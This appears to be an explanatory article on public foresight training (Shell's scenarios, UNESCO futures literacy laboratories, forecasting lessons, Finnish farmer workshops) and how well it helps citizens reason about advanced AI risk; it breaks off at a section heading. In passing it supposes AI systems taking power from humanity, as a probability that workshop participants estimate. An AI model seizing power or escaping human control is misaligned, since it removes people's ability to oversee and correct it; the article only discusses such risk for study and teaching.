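# Public foresight training and reasoning about advanced AI risk

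## What foresight training is and what it is supposed to teach

Foresight training is any organised teaching or exercise that aims to improve how people think about possible futures. Oil companies, schools, United Nations agencies and intelligence services have run some form of it. Training can last less than an hour or a full school year, and participants may produce anything from a story set in 2050 to a probability estimate.

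Some organisers now use foresight training to prepare the public for decisions about artificial intelligence. Transformative AI is AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Advanced AI risk is the chance of severe, large-scale harm from highly capable AI, through misuse, loss of human control or concentration of power. Citizens in a democracy have a say in how much of that risk to accept. It is an open question whether the training helps them reason about it or mostly gives them stories.

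### Four families of program

The scenario workshop, in which a group builds or works through several contrasting accounts of the future, is the oldest kind of foresight training. The business magazine strategy+business traces the method to the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a young analyst at the American defence research institute RAND, began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons.

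Royal Dutch/Shell carried the idea into business. *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023) dates the start to 1965, with a planning activity that drew on Kahn's method. But Pierre Wack, the economist who directed Shell's scenario work in the 1970s, describes the 1965 system in *Scenarios* (1985) as a conventional six-year plan and puts the decision to try scenarios in 1971.

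In September 1972 his team showed Shell's top managers two sets of scenarios. In one, producing countries held back oil around 1975 and prices rose steeply. In the other, supply kept up with demand, and the team worked out what that would take. One version needed 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada. It also needed governments willing to deplete their oilfields for money they could not spend, and years without a war or accident that required spare capacity. The planners called it the "three-miracles" scenario. The real disruption came in the autumn of 1973, sooner than they had expected.

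Wack did not consider the 1972 exercise a success, because some months later no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on it. He concluded that his real job was to change how managers saw the world. The three-miracles scenario already served that purpose. The planners thought it next to impossible and included it to show managers how much their ordinary plans took for granted. Scenario work at Shell therefore combined opening people's minds with persuading them of the planners' view on oil, which happened to be right.

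Scenario workshops are still widely used. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes their usual product as a small set of contrasting, plausible futures that are not meant as predictions. In tabletop exercises, a closely related method, participants role-play a crisis or decision game set in an imagined future.

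Futures literacy is UNESCO's name for the ability to notice and change the assumptions people use to imagine the future. Riel Miller, who joined UNESCO as head of foresight in 2012 and built the program, compares this ability to reading and writing in Futures Literacy Norway's *An Interview with Riel Miller from UNESCO* (2020). Miller's *Transforming the Future* (2018) reports on more than thirty Futures Literacy Laboratories, facilitated group sessions that draw out participants' assumptions about the future, challenge those assumptions with an unfamiliar future, and ask for new questions. One laboratory, held in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in early 2014, was about how young people become adults. Participants started from the familiar picture of growing up in fixed steps and came to doubt that "youth" and "adult" fitted the roles people had in a community after civil war. Miller says explicitly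 that futures literacy has nothing to do with accurate prediction.

Robert Jungk, a German-born writer, had similar aims some decades earlier. He and Norbert Müllert developed the future workshop, in which citizens first criticise the present, then imagine a utopia, then plan steps towards it. The Robert Jungk Bibliothek's page *Future Workshops* dates the method's beginnings to the early 1960s, while Participedia, an online catalogue of participation methods, dates them to the 1970s in its entry *Future Workshop*. Jungk's motive was political. He thought governments, armies and industry paid experts to describe futures that suited them, while the people who would have to live in those futures had hardly any influence.

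School and university courses include this kind of exercise. In Uruguay, a program named Teach the Future works alongside a UNESCO Chair, a teaching and research group that carries the agency's name. SARAS Institute's *UNESCO Chair on Sociocultural Anticipation* lists training at all levels of formal education among the group's activities. This matches UNESCO's general position, reported in Global Policy's *In the Age of Recurring Systemic Crises*, that schools should introduce thinking about the future at every level. Professionals can take courses too. Isaacs (2025), in *Redefining futures literacy with Riel Miller*, describes a new certificate in strategic foresight at the DeGroote business school in Canada, where Miller, who has left his UNESCO post, sits on the advisory council.

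Forecasting lessons teach people to estimate the probability of an event and then check the estimate against what happens. They grew out of work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who in 2005 published an analysis of about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* gives one of the questions as an example, which asked in September 2011 who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012.

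Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, also wrote a lesson of less than an hour and gave it to randomly chosen volunteers. The checklist for forecasters in *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) includes questioning their views, using plausible scenarios and exploring their assumptions. A forecasting lesson can thus contain a small scenario exercise, and the families of foresight training overlap more than one would expect from their names.

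### Kinds of future and kinds of uncertainty

People who teach foresight usually separate possible futures, which could happen, from probable futures, which are likely to happen, and preferable futures, which people want. These are easy to confuse in conversation. Someone who says "AI will cure most cancers" may mean that it could, that it probably will, or that it should. Forecasting lessons deal with probable futures and scenario workshops mainly with possible ones, while participants in the utopia phase of a future workshop describe the future they want. A person can improve at one of these without improving at the others.

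Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*. In a "small world", one can list every possible outcome and the only unknown is which will occur. An election among declared candidates comes close. In a "large world", nobody can complete the list because some outcomes haven't been thought of yet. Plainer names for the two are listable and unlistable uncertainty. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that probabilities properly apply only to the listable kind, because shares that add up to 100% make sense only over a complete list. They place most real systems somewhere between the extremes, and note that uncertainty is closer to listable over a short horizon, since fewer things can happen by next March than by 2050.

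Forecasters partly get around the problem by splitting a large question into small, dated ones, so that "yes" and "no" cover every possible answer. But the small questions may miss what matters. A set of dated questions about the internet written in 1990 would probably have included little about social media.

Scenario writers can cover a subject more broadly, but their claims are harder to check. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on context, so a person who talks this way can never be wrong. If the event doesn't happen, they can say that it nearly did or that it still will. On a subject like AI, trainers therefore face an awkward choice between questions that someone can check and questions that cover the subject.

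### Why advanced AI risk is a hard case

Forecasting lessons tell people to start with a base rate, meaning how often this kind of event has happened before. Transformative AI has no past cases, so a forecaster has to pick a stand-in, such as earlier inventions or arms races, and the forecast depends heavily on that choice.

AI also changes while people are learning about it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, found that the horizon on mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March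 2025. A course that picked its examples in September would be badly out of date by the following summer.

The speed of the trend is better established than any single time horizon in it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for more error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A long horizon is also a narrower achievement than it sounds, because AI agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks on it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

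Experts looking at these numbers disagree widely. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Eleven days later, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal figures from OpenAI and Google contradict such forecasts. By his calculation, estimates based on METR's chart give task lengths 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times Google's.

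A citizen cannot easily judge this, partly because much of the evidence is private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

### Four reasoning skills

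Four skills cover most of what foresight programs promise to teach and an outsider could test.

Keeping several outcomes in view means considering multiple ways things may go that differ in kind. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, an article on Wack's ideas, quotes his rule that good scenarios describe "different worlds, not different outcomes in the same world". Two scenarios that differ only in whether unemployment is 8% or 12% describe the same world. A test question could be: "Describe three ways society might look in 2040 if AI can do most office work, such that a policy that suits one of them would fail in another." A marker could then count how many of the three differ in kind.

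Forecasting lessons aim most directly at teaching people to give calibrated probabilities. A person is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about seven in ten of the events they give a 70% chance should occur. Overconfidence means stating ranges that are too narrow, or probabilities that are too extreme, for what one knows.

Chang and colleagues illustrate overconfidence with the American intelligence agencies' estimate, made before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction. The agencies expressed high confidence, but an official commission later found no such weapons. Chang and colleagues found no sign that the analysts had considered the base rate, which was about 13% for all countries (26 of 194) and 17% for the Middle East (3 of 18). Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so analysts had good reason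 to go well above 17%, but near-certainty needed further justification. One wrong forecast is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% is wrong one time in ten. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts, which researchers grade with the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast.

A long series of questions would test the skill, and one about AI could be "What is the probability that by 30 June 2027 METR will have reported a time horizon above 100 hours for any public model?" Extending the current trend from 27 hours gives about 110 hours by that date. A careful forecaster would also allow for the trend changing and for METR publishing late.

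Updating on evidence means changing one's mind by the right amount. Suppose a forecaster is asked, "Last month you put the chance that AI will do most AI research by 2030 at 30%. An independent evaluator now reports that one company's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. What is your figure today?" A chance of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. If such a report is twice as likely in a world on its way to automated research as in a world that is not, the odds become 6 to 7, or 46%. Staying at 30% would give the report no weight, while jumping to 95% would treat it as about 44 times likelier in the first world than in the second, which is implausibly strong evidence for one redacted report to provide. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters made both kinds of error, but that updating too little was the bigger problem.

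Stating assumptions and tracing what follows from them is the skill closest to Miller's futures literacy. Wack gives the simplest illustration of the tracing. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows about it can work out that trouble will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. With AI, the chain is longer and some links are in doubt. This question tests the skill: "An expert says that AI will soon do most AI research and that superintelligence will therefore follow. What has to be true for the 'therefore' to hold?"

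Davidson (2026) works through this problem in public in *Updates from METR report*. He breaks the reasoning into the links of a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces more capable AI. METR's assessment changed his view of the first link a lot but the second only a little, because a shortage of computing power could still hold research back. So he now expects automated research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that a runaway acceleration would follow. Readers who disagree with how he weighs the evidence can see which link they disagree about.

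The four skills do not determine which future people should want. Deliberation also requires people to think about that, and a workshop on preferable futures may help them do so without improving any of the four skills.

### Two expectations, and evidence that could tell them apart

Supporters of foresight training expect it to equip citizens to deliberate. Jungk hoped to get people affected by change to take part in it. Global Policy presents futures-literacy dialogue as a way to make people feel involved and to broaden the scope of politics. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that opponents in a polarised debate would make more careful claims if they had to enter a forecasting tournament, where everyone could see their wrong forecasts. One plausible mechanism behind these hopes is that people who can name the assumptions in a frightening or comforting story are less easily swayed by it.

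The rival expectation is that people mostly learn stock narratives from training. These are ready-made stories about the future, such as robot revolt or technological rescue, that people repeat without examining their assumptions. On a subject like AI, whoever writes the scenarios and chooses the facilitator usually knows far more than the participants and may have a cause to promote. Shell's planners used scenarios to persuade managers of a conclusion, and the technique would have worked as well if the planners had been wrong.

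Participants can also bring the stock narrative with them. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by González and Heracleous of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a team drew up three futures that took commercial spaceflight seriously. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders rejected them and wrote their own, in which the centre kept its traditional role. Some of the rejected ideas later shaped its partnerships and strategy, however, so the case gives both camps some support.

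Researchers can test the two expectations against each other. If training builds skill, trained people should do better on questions the organiser never discussed, and groups that worked through opposite scenarios should not end up with opposite opinions. If training instead gives people stories, their opinions should shift towards whichever scenario their group received, and their answers to new questions should not improve. Satisfaction would not distinguish the two, since people may well leave a good workshop feeling more open-minded in either case.

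Many foresight scholars distrust the experiments that could check this, because they think a scenario exercise works through many steps and through the particular people in the room, and a laboratory removes both. Derbyshire and colleagues share much of that outlook but still want experiments that test a few parts of the process at a time, in varied settings. They note that there are at least 23 ways of constructing scenarios and that researchers have tested few of them.

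By how well they can separate skill from story, the kinds of evidence rank roughly like this:

1. Scored forecasting trials. Chance decides who gets the lesson and events decide who judged better, so an organiser's favourite story earns nothing unless it comes true. The limit is that they cover only questions with a date and an answer.
2. Laboratory and field experiments on scenarios, which also assign people at random but usually have to rely on a researcher's marking of the answers.
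3. Survey experiments that show different stories about AI to different random groups. These are the most direct check on whether stories move opinion, and they reveal little about skill.
4. School studies, which carry real weight when there is a comparison class. Without one, pupils may simply have grown older or got used to the test.
5. Citizens' panels, in which ordinary people, usually drawn by lot, hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Members' views before and after are informative, but the experts, the reading and the conversation all act at once.
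6. Content studies of the futures that people and scenario authors produce. They can identify a stock narrative and cannot show who passed it on.
7. Participants' own accounts, for the reason already given about satisfaction.
8. Organisers' reports. Bayer, in *Transformative learning through Robert Jungk's "Future Workshop"*, supports the method's value for learning with the practical experience of people who moderate such workshops, and Bayer works at the Jungk library, which has run more than a hundred of these projects itself.

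## What participants say: futures literacy laboratories and futures workshops

Most of the evidence for futures literacy comes from participants' own comments on a session, collected in a questionnaire on the last afternoon, in an interview some months later, or in a recording of the session itself. How much an outsider can learn from these comments depends partly on what participants did in the session.

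### Three hours on the future of work

Most of the Futures Literacy Laboratories in Miller's collection lasted one or two days. Facilitators also run shorter ones. *Example of a Futures Literacy Laboratory*, a facilitator's guide produced with European Commission support, includes a timetable for a three-hour session on work in 2070.

| Start | What participants do | Prompt or instruction |
|---|---|---|
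| 0:00 | Hear a short introduction | Keep it simple |
| 0:05 | Stand on an imaginary line on the floor, then move along a second one | Is the future bright or bleak? Can I influence it? |
| 0:15 | Phase 1: close their eyes, "wake up" in 2070 and note what work is like | Describe a future you would bet on |
| 0:30 | Sort the notes into four layers on a poster | Don't worry about the right layer |
| 0:50 | Do the same for a future they want, then compare groups | There is no right or wrong |
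| 1:25 | Phase 2: hear a short story about a future that is neither likely nor attractive, and answer three questions alone before sharing | "What is your first response?" "What makes you curious about this future?" "What did you take for granted?" |
| 1:45 | Build a model of that world from paper clips, balloons and cups | Not too much discussion |
| 2:05 | Phase 3: return to the present, compare the futures, and agree on three new questions per group | What seems less important now than before? |
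| 2:30 | Go over the process and say goodbye | "In the future I want to…" |

The four layers belong to causal layered analysis, a method that the futures scholar Sohail Inayatullah published in 1998. The top layer is for what is visible, such as headlines and numbers. The second is for the systems that produce those things, the third for the beliefs that support the systems, and the fourth for the myths and metaphors that people seldom say aloud. Someone who writes "robots look after the elderly" on the top layer might put care insurance on the second, a belief in efficiency on the third and "the tireless servant" on the fourth. The sorting is meant to get people to say more about their picture than they otherwise would.

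Facilitators also ask participants to describe 2070 in the present tense, without explaining how the world got there.

On this timetable participants spend 70 minutes on futures they expect or want, 40 minutes on the unfamiliar one and 25 minutes comparing them. The comparison may get less time in practice, because two of the 15-minute slots in the first phase each contain 20 minutes of activity, five of silent writing and fifteen of sharing.

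### Why the strange future comes in the middle

In one of the guide's sample stories, technology has stopped developing by 2070. Suppose a participant had predicted robot carers in the first phase. When the facilitator asks what she took for granted, she may realize she assumed that machines would steadily improve, which had seemed too obvious to write down. She may also notice that the future she wanted depended on the same assumption. In another sample story, people get paid for leisure and work for free, which would reveal a different assumption, perhaps that pay makes an activity count as work.

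The story has to be neither likely nor attractive because, in Miller's account, people normally think about the future to predict or to plan. Participants would argue about the odds of a likely story and start working out how to reach an attractive one. When they can do neither, he expects them to look at what any picture of the future is made of. He puts the exercise second because people need a picture of their own to compare it with, and because it is by far the hardest part. To illustrate the difficulty, he imagines a time traveller who visits an age before compulsory schooling and tries to describe a society with schools. We can picture that society easily because we live in one, but people of that age had no such experience to draw on. Participants have the same problem when a facilitator asks them to imagine a world where schools hardly matter and learning matters to everything.

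The theory is plausible, and some moments in the case studies fit it. But facilitators in many of the laboratories adapted the same scenario, the Learning Intensive Society, which Miller wrote in 2004 and which drops many of the usual assumptions about industry, jobs and schools. He concedes that a ready-made scenario has a serious disadvantage, because it does not grow out of the community that uses it, but says that time and money left little choice.

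Some evidence suggests that participants picked up ideas from the scenario as well as a habit of questioning. In May 2015 the Organisation internationale de la Francophonie, the association of French-speaking countries, ran a laboratory on Africa in 2035 using a version called the African Knowledge Society. Three of the five groups built models of a world without borders or nationalities. That December, in Rabat, four groups used the scenario to think about water and slums in 2045. One imagined the state fading away in favour of wandering communities, and another imagined Africa without borders. These may have been the existing hopes of people who work for international organisations, and regional integration had already come up in the first phase of the Francophonie laboratory. Nobody gave a comparable group a different scenario, so the case studies leave both explanations open.

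Two other design choices matter when a laboratory is about advanced AI risk. Facilitators in most of the UNESCO laboratories had instructions to steer groups away from dystopias, because collapse is easy to imagine and people then stop discussing their assumptions. They also steered groups away from cause-and-effect stories, which take a long time and tend to end in arguments that nobody can settle. Both reasons make sense in a one-day workshop, but the worry that people could lose control of AI is about a bad outcome and the steps that lead to it. A participant who never discusses those steps gets no practice at tracing consequences.

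In 2014 a team in Tanzania asked almost 400 people how the country would cope if aid, foreign investment and tourism dried up. The team then published two ways the country might respond, one built on sharing the hardship and one on free enterprise, in the Kiswahili daily with the largest circulation. The team said it was hard to tell whether the exercise had affected public debate. A laboratory on AI could similarly ask participants how they would respond to a shock.

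Participants do not practise giving probabilities. Miller writes that in the first phase they commonly come to see that the premises behind probabilistic forecasts are unconvincing. Facilitators also avoid debates about which assumptions are better founded, so participants do not practise updating on evidence. Forecasting lessons start from the opposite view of prediction, so someone who attended both would have to work out when to use each approach.

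### What organisers asked on the way out

Some of the fourteen case studies in Miller's book include surveys. At the Francophonie laboratory, which had 39 participants, 47% said beforehand that they had no expertise in methods for thinking about the future, and 53% called themselves beginners. Afterwards the figures were 24% and 76%, and 94% said their understanding of anticipation had evolved. The organisers, who also wrote the chapter, do not say how many people answered. Only 17 or 34 respondents, out of a possible 39, would produce all these percentages. If 17 people answered, the move from "no expertise" to "beginner" amounts to four people.

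A futures literacy laboratory in Bangkok in September 2015 had 40 participants. UNESCO chose 20 of them from applicants, all educators with at least five years' experience. UNESCO offices, partner bodies and the host university invited the rest. Of the 29 participants who filled in the survey, 20 said the event had changed how they thought about education and learning, four said it had not, and five said they had gained ideas but were unsure whether their view had changed.

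UNESCO's Bangkok office asked participants again in April 2016, seven months later. None of the five projects that the groups had designed was fully under way, but 20 respondents had done something that drew on the laboratory directly or indirectly. That is a better sign than an exit survey can give, because doing something takes effort. However, the respondents' jobs already involved planning education for the future, and "indirectly" is a broad category.

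The most informative survey answer came from a leadership event in the Philippines, where over 100 secondary-school students took part in a shortened laboratory. Of the 102 who answered the survey, 98 said their understanding of leadership had changed. The organisers also asked whether there is one ideal future, and 60% of respondents said yes. This was a rare survey question to which the organisers had a wrong answer in mind, since the method aims to get people to consider many futures. More than half of the respondents must therefore have reported a change in their thinking while giving the answer that the organisers hoped to move them away from.

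This result deserves only limited weight. The students reported a change in their idea of leadership, and a student who said yes may only have meant that she knows which future she would like best. Nobody asked the question at the start, so the 60% could be a rise or a fall. Still, this question was about what the students thought, while the others were about whether they felt they had changed.

Richards (2022), in *Learning Through the Looking Glass*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku in Finland, examined all fourteen case studies to find what they were based on. Richards identified a survey in five and marked a sixth, the Bangkok chapter, as unclear. For the others, it was mostly impossible to tell what the reports were based on. Richards knew of only one systematic evaluation of whether the laboratories build futures literacy, by Damhof and colleagues in 2020.

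### The Turku recordings

Richards had better material, from a laboratory on how harbours could reach net-zero emissions that researchers from the Finland Futures Research Centre ran in the port of Turku on 24 and 25 October 2019. The 18 participants included port and maritime people from Turku, Valencia, Piraeus and Cyprus. Six of the 18 worked for the European climate programme that paid for the event or belonged to the event's design team. Six organisers also joined the groups, one of them as a "planted" participant, so a quarter of the people at the tables were there to make the method work.

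The thesis draws on transcripts of about 65,000 words, mainly the 38,000 from the second day, when participants looked back and discussed what to do next. Six months later, Richards also interviewed four facilitators, but no participants.

Richards sorted the remarks using a framework by the learning theorists Wenger-Trayner and Wenger-Trayner, which distinguishes several kinds of value that people get from learning together. Immediate value comes from taking part, such as hearing another view. Potential value is an insight or skill that people take away, and applied value comes from using it. Enabling value concerns the support that learning needs, and strategic value concerns the people outside the group who have to be won over. The framework is more useful than asking whether people enjoyed the day, because it separates having an insight from using it. At Turku the applied value consisted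 entirely of plans, and Richards says that the material cannot show whether anything lasted after the event.

One planner concluded that long-term planning, the core of their career, could not cope with real novelty, and called this "a complete crash of my world". The same group complained that consultants' scenarios offered only business as usual, utopia or disaster. These are specific statements about assumptions, the fourth of the reasoning skills, and are stronger evidence than a ticked box on a questionnaire.

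But the method is meant to teach this criticism of extrapolation, so a participant who had truly seen a hidden assumption and one who had only learned the facilitators' vocabulary would say much the same thing on the second day. The prompts did not help distinguish the two. One asked participants to name their assumptions at the beginning "and how are they different now", which assumes that they had changed. Richards acknowledges that the participants had chosen to come and may already have been dissatisfied with the usual methods, and that another researcher would have drawn different conclusions from the same transcripts.

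The interviews with facilitators are more sobering. Facilitators described participants falling back on "canned futures", stock narratives they had brought with them from industry or the green-growth debate. They also saw participants treat the Learning Intensive Society as an ideal to work towards. They said this misunderstanding is common when nobody stresses enough that the scenario is disposable. A scenario meant to loosen people's attachment to stories therefore sometimes became a new favourite, though the thesis gives no count of how often this happened.

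Richards also reports an objection from the education researchers Facer and Sriprakash, who argued in 2021 that futures literacy favours one view of the world, centred on novelty, and neglects what persists, such as inequality and entrenched power. Richards replies that a futures-literate person needs to "walk on two legs", using planning and openness to novelty together. This is a fair answer in theory, but participants in a one-day event mostly practise openness to novelty.

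### A questionnaire for futures consciousness

Researchers who want numbers have a questionnaire. Lalot, Ahvenharju and colleagues (2019), in *Aware of the future?*, set out to measure futures consciousness, a person's capacity to understand, anticipate and prepare for the future. They divide it into five parts:

- time perspective, or thinking about the long term;
- agency beliefs, the sense that one's own actions make a difference;
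- openness to alternatives;
- systems perception, or seeing how things hang together;
- concern for others, including future generations.

Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well statements describe them, such as "I think about how things might be in the future" (time perspective) and "I am often on the lookout for new ideas" (openness).

The team began with 160 statements from fifteen existing psychological scales. After a first study with 539 Americans, they kept 30 and gave these to 594 others. In half of this second sample, the answers seemed to fall into seven clusters, not five. The researchers dropped ten statements that clustered badly or did not fit the theory, and tested the remaining 20 on the other half. The five-part model passed, though narrowly on one fit index (.905, against a customary minimum of .90). Altogether, 1,301 people took part, in English, French and Finnish.

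A month later, 59 of the Americans filled in the questionnaire again. Their two scores correlated at .76, and the average fell only slightly, from 3.96 to 3.89, so scores are fairly stable without training. The average was already about 4 out of 5, which leaves limited room for a workshop to show a gain.

Some statements in the scale worked poorly, so Lalot, Ahvenharju and Minkkinen (2021) revised it in *Aware of the Future?* and tested it on a representative sample of 1,684 British people. The new version worked better. High scorers reported more political engagement and civic action, much as high scorers in 2019 had reported helping others more, having greener habits and being more active citizens.

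All of these behaviours were self-reported, however. People who see themselves as responsible and far-sighted will score high on both the scale and the list of good deeds, so the correlation could come partly from self-image. The scale also combines abilities with values, so a workshop that only made people kinder would raise the total. Openness to alternatives resembles keeping several outcomes in view, and systems perception resembles tracing consequences, but respondents rate themselves on both and nobody checks the ratings. The scale does not cover calibrated probabilities or updating on evidence.

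### Two workshops with Finnish farmers

Armanto (2024), in *Futures participation as anticipatory practice*, used the scale to test whether futures workshops empower the people who attend, as organisers usually assume. The study covered two one-day workshops held in November 2017 at agricultural colleges in Mustiala and Tuorla, in southern Finland. The first had 31 participants, including 16 farmers, and the second had 16, including 7 farmers. The others were advisers, project workers, researchers and students. Organisers had advertised in local newspapers and through mailing lists, and anyone could come.

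These were futures workshops in the tradition of Robert Jungk, with no deliberately strange scenario partway through. Participants pictured their own lives twenty years ahead, listened to a futures researcher and then a farmer, and returned to their first pictures to see whether anything had changed. They then discussed farming that takes the climate into account, using a futures wheel, a diagram for exploring the many sides of an issue. Finally, they sketched a future they hoped for and described actions that could bring it about.

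Participants received the questionnaire online two days before the workshop, and those who had not answered it filled it in on paper when they arrived. They received it again two weeks after the workshop. Of the 47 people who came, 26 answered both times.

The scores showed no change, either in the total or in any of the five parts. Rises and falls in the total balanced out almost exactly (p = 1.00). At Mustiala the median score rose from 3.75 to 3.89. At Tuorla, where only seven people answered twice, it fell from 4.25 to 3.94. Groups that start unusually high tend to drift back towards the average on a second measurement whatever happens in between, so this drop is probably weak evidence of the Tuorla workshop's effect.

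The Finnish study's sample of 26 was small enough to miss real gains. By the usual standard, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With 26 pairs of scores, that requires an average gain of about 0.57 standard deviations of the individual changes. (Dividing 2.8 by the square root of 26 gives 0.55, and the correction for a small sample adds the rest.) In Lalot and colleagues' retest, scores had a standard deviation of about 0.43 and correlated at .76, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.30 for individual changes. If changes in the Finnish study varied as much, the smallest gain it could reliably detect was around 0.17 points on the scale, or roughly what happens if everybody moves up one point on three of the sixteen statements. It would have detected a gain half that size less than one time in three. Reliably detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations would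 take about 200 pairs.

If the average change was close to zero, as p = 1.00 suggests, the same figures put the plausible range at about 0.12 points in either direction. The null result is therefore evidence against a big gain, but a small one remains possible. This assumes that the Finnish scores varied as much as the American ones, and they may have been noisier. Three of the five parts of the scale proved unreliable in this sample, so Armanto removed two statements and reduced time perspective to a single statement, about thinking how things might be in the future. Because 25 of the 26 respondents already agreed with that statement before the workshop, it could hardly have shown an improvement.

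Armanto does point to an encouraging rise in the number of people who agreed with each statement about agency and each of the two about systems perception. The largest rise, from 14 to 20 people, was on one of the systems statements. But there were sixteen statements, and a shift of this size on one of them could easily be luck. The number who agreed with one of the statements about concern for others fell from 10 to 8.

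Armanto offers three reasons for the lack of change: many participants already had good habits of mind, one day may be too short to shift something close to a personality trait, and the sample was small. All three are reasonable, and the second is a problem for organisers because most futures workshops last a day or two.

Armanto surveyed the 23 farmers three months after the workshops, received 13 replies, and interviewed six of them in the spring. These responses were much more positive. One farmer wrote that learning to think in a wider perspective had made them less negative, because worrying alone makes thinking "blurry and gloomy". Another contrasted the event with "100 ha of solitude". From the interviews, Armanto identified five things farmers were doing in connection with the workshop: weighing alternatives, widening their perspective, working out where to go, developing the farm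 and connecting with others. The paper concludes that the farmers had absorbed the experience into their daily lives.

Some of this is hard to attribute to the workshop. One farmer said that they turn every scenario over in their head before buying a field, maybe even too much, but anyone would learn that habit from farming. Armanto chose interviewees whose survey answers had raised further questions. Armanto also knew them and had visited their homes, and some had begun to forget the workshop day. Armanto says that the interviews describe possible uses of the experience but do not prove a direct effect.

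The best-supported effect is social. Several farmers said in their own words that it helped to find out that others shared their worries and were acting on them, and one thought that people who feel less alone find the courage to act on their values in view of their neighbours. This is not one of the four reasoning skills, but it could matter a good deal for democratic deliberation, because people who feel alone with a worry may not turn up to discuss it.

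### Is awareness enough?

Supporters of futures literacy reply that their sessions aim at awareness, and that only participants can say whether they have become aware of something. Richards argues similarly that researchers have to rely on what participants report because nobody can observe learning directly, and that nobody can know whether participants would have reached the same insight another way.

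The reply is sound for some claims. A farmer is the best authority on whether she feels less alone, feels hopeful or wants to come to another meeting. The reply is weaker for the claims that matter most to foresight training. Participants who say they have become aware of their assumptions may be wrong about which ones they hold, or may overlook the important ones. People also overestimate how well they understand complicated causes and effects, according to research that Lalot and colleagues cite when explaining systems perception. Yet their scale measures systems perception by asking people to rate themselves.

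Self-ratings can also understate learning. In Miller's design, participants should begin to doubt their ability to use the future by the end of the first phase, and he writes of alerting them to their own "futures illiteracy". Someone who arrived confident in that ability might give themselves a lower score because they had learned something. So a flat average like the Finnish one could hide real learning, a rising one could come from flattery, and larger samples would not fix either problem.

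Miller's statement of purpose suggests a solution. He writes that the first goal of any such process is to make assumptions about the future "explicit and observable". If they are observable, someone other than the participant can examine them. Some weeks after a laboratory, researchers could give participants a short article on a subject nobody had discussed there, such as a forecast that AI will do most office work by 2035. They would ask participants to identify the article's assumptions and say what would follow if one of them failed. People on the waiting list for the next laboratory would answer the same questions, and markers would score all the answers without knowing who had attended. Scholars who distrust experiments on foresight would have less to object to, since the workshop itself would not change.

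## What organisers report: AI scenario workshops, tabletop exercises and courses on AI risk

Facilitators in most of the UNESCO laboratories steered groups away from disasters, whereas organisers of exercises on advanced AI place people in a simulated crisis or have them write out the steps that could lead to one. Participants therefore practise the cause-and-effect thinking that the laboratories left out. Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from the organisers' after-action reports, which record what participants said, wanted and argued about.

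### Writing a scenario in stages

Some workshops combine scenario writing with forecasting. In one, each participant wrote a five-stage account of how the world would get from the present to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Participants then reviewed, discussed and revised these accounts in groups of three. The organisers gave them questions, such as when a reviewer would expect superintelligence if the scenario came true up to a given stage. Reviewers also estimated, on the same assumption, the chance that AI would take power away from humanity and the chance of a good future. The last session left time for open discussion and more revision.

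These estimates attach numbers to a story, so people can check whether the numbers are consistent. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of an AI takeover at 20% and thinks the third stage of a colleague's scenario has a one-in-four chance of happening. She says that seeing it happen would move her to 50%. Her estimate must then fall to 10% if it doesn't happen, because a quarter of 50 plus three quarters of 10 makes 20. If she would stay at 20% in that case, at least one of her numbers is wrong, and she can find that out right away. Reviewers therefore practise giving probabilities and updating them on imaginary evidence.

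The organisers judged the workshop by a feedback form. Nearly all of the 23 people who filled it in called the day a good use of their time, and they generally got more from the writing than from the discussion. One organiser thought the main benefit was that it made people do something they had been meaning to do.

A later version, for a student group, began with two hours of reading and discussion, followed by four hours of silent writing and small-group talk. Its organisers dropped the estimates about other people's scenarios and thought this improved the workshop, although participants had practised updating by making those estimates. The organisers added forecasts of how AI would score on seven benchmarks on 31 January 2025. Anyone could check these forecasts after that date, and pooling answers from many workshops could give some evidence of how well calibrated participants were.

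### A crisis in two turns

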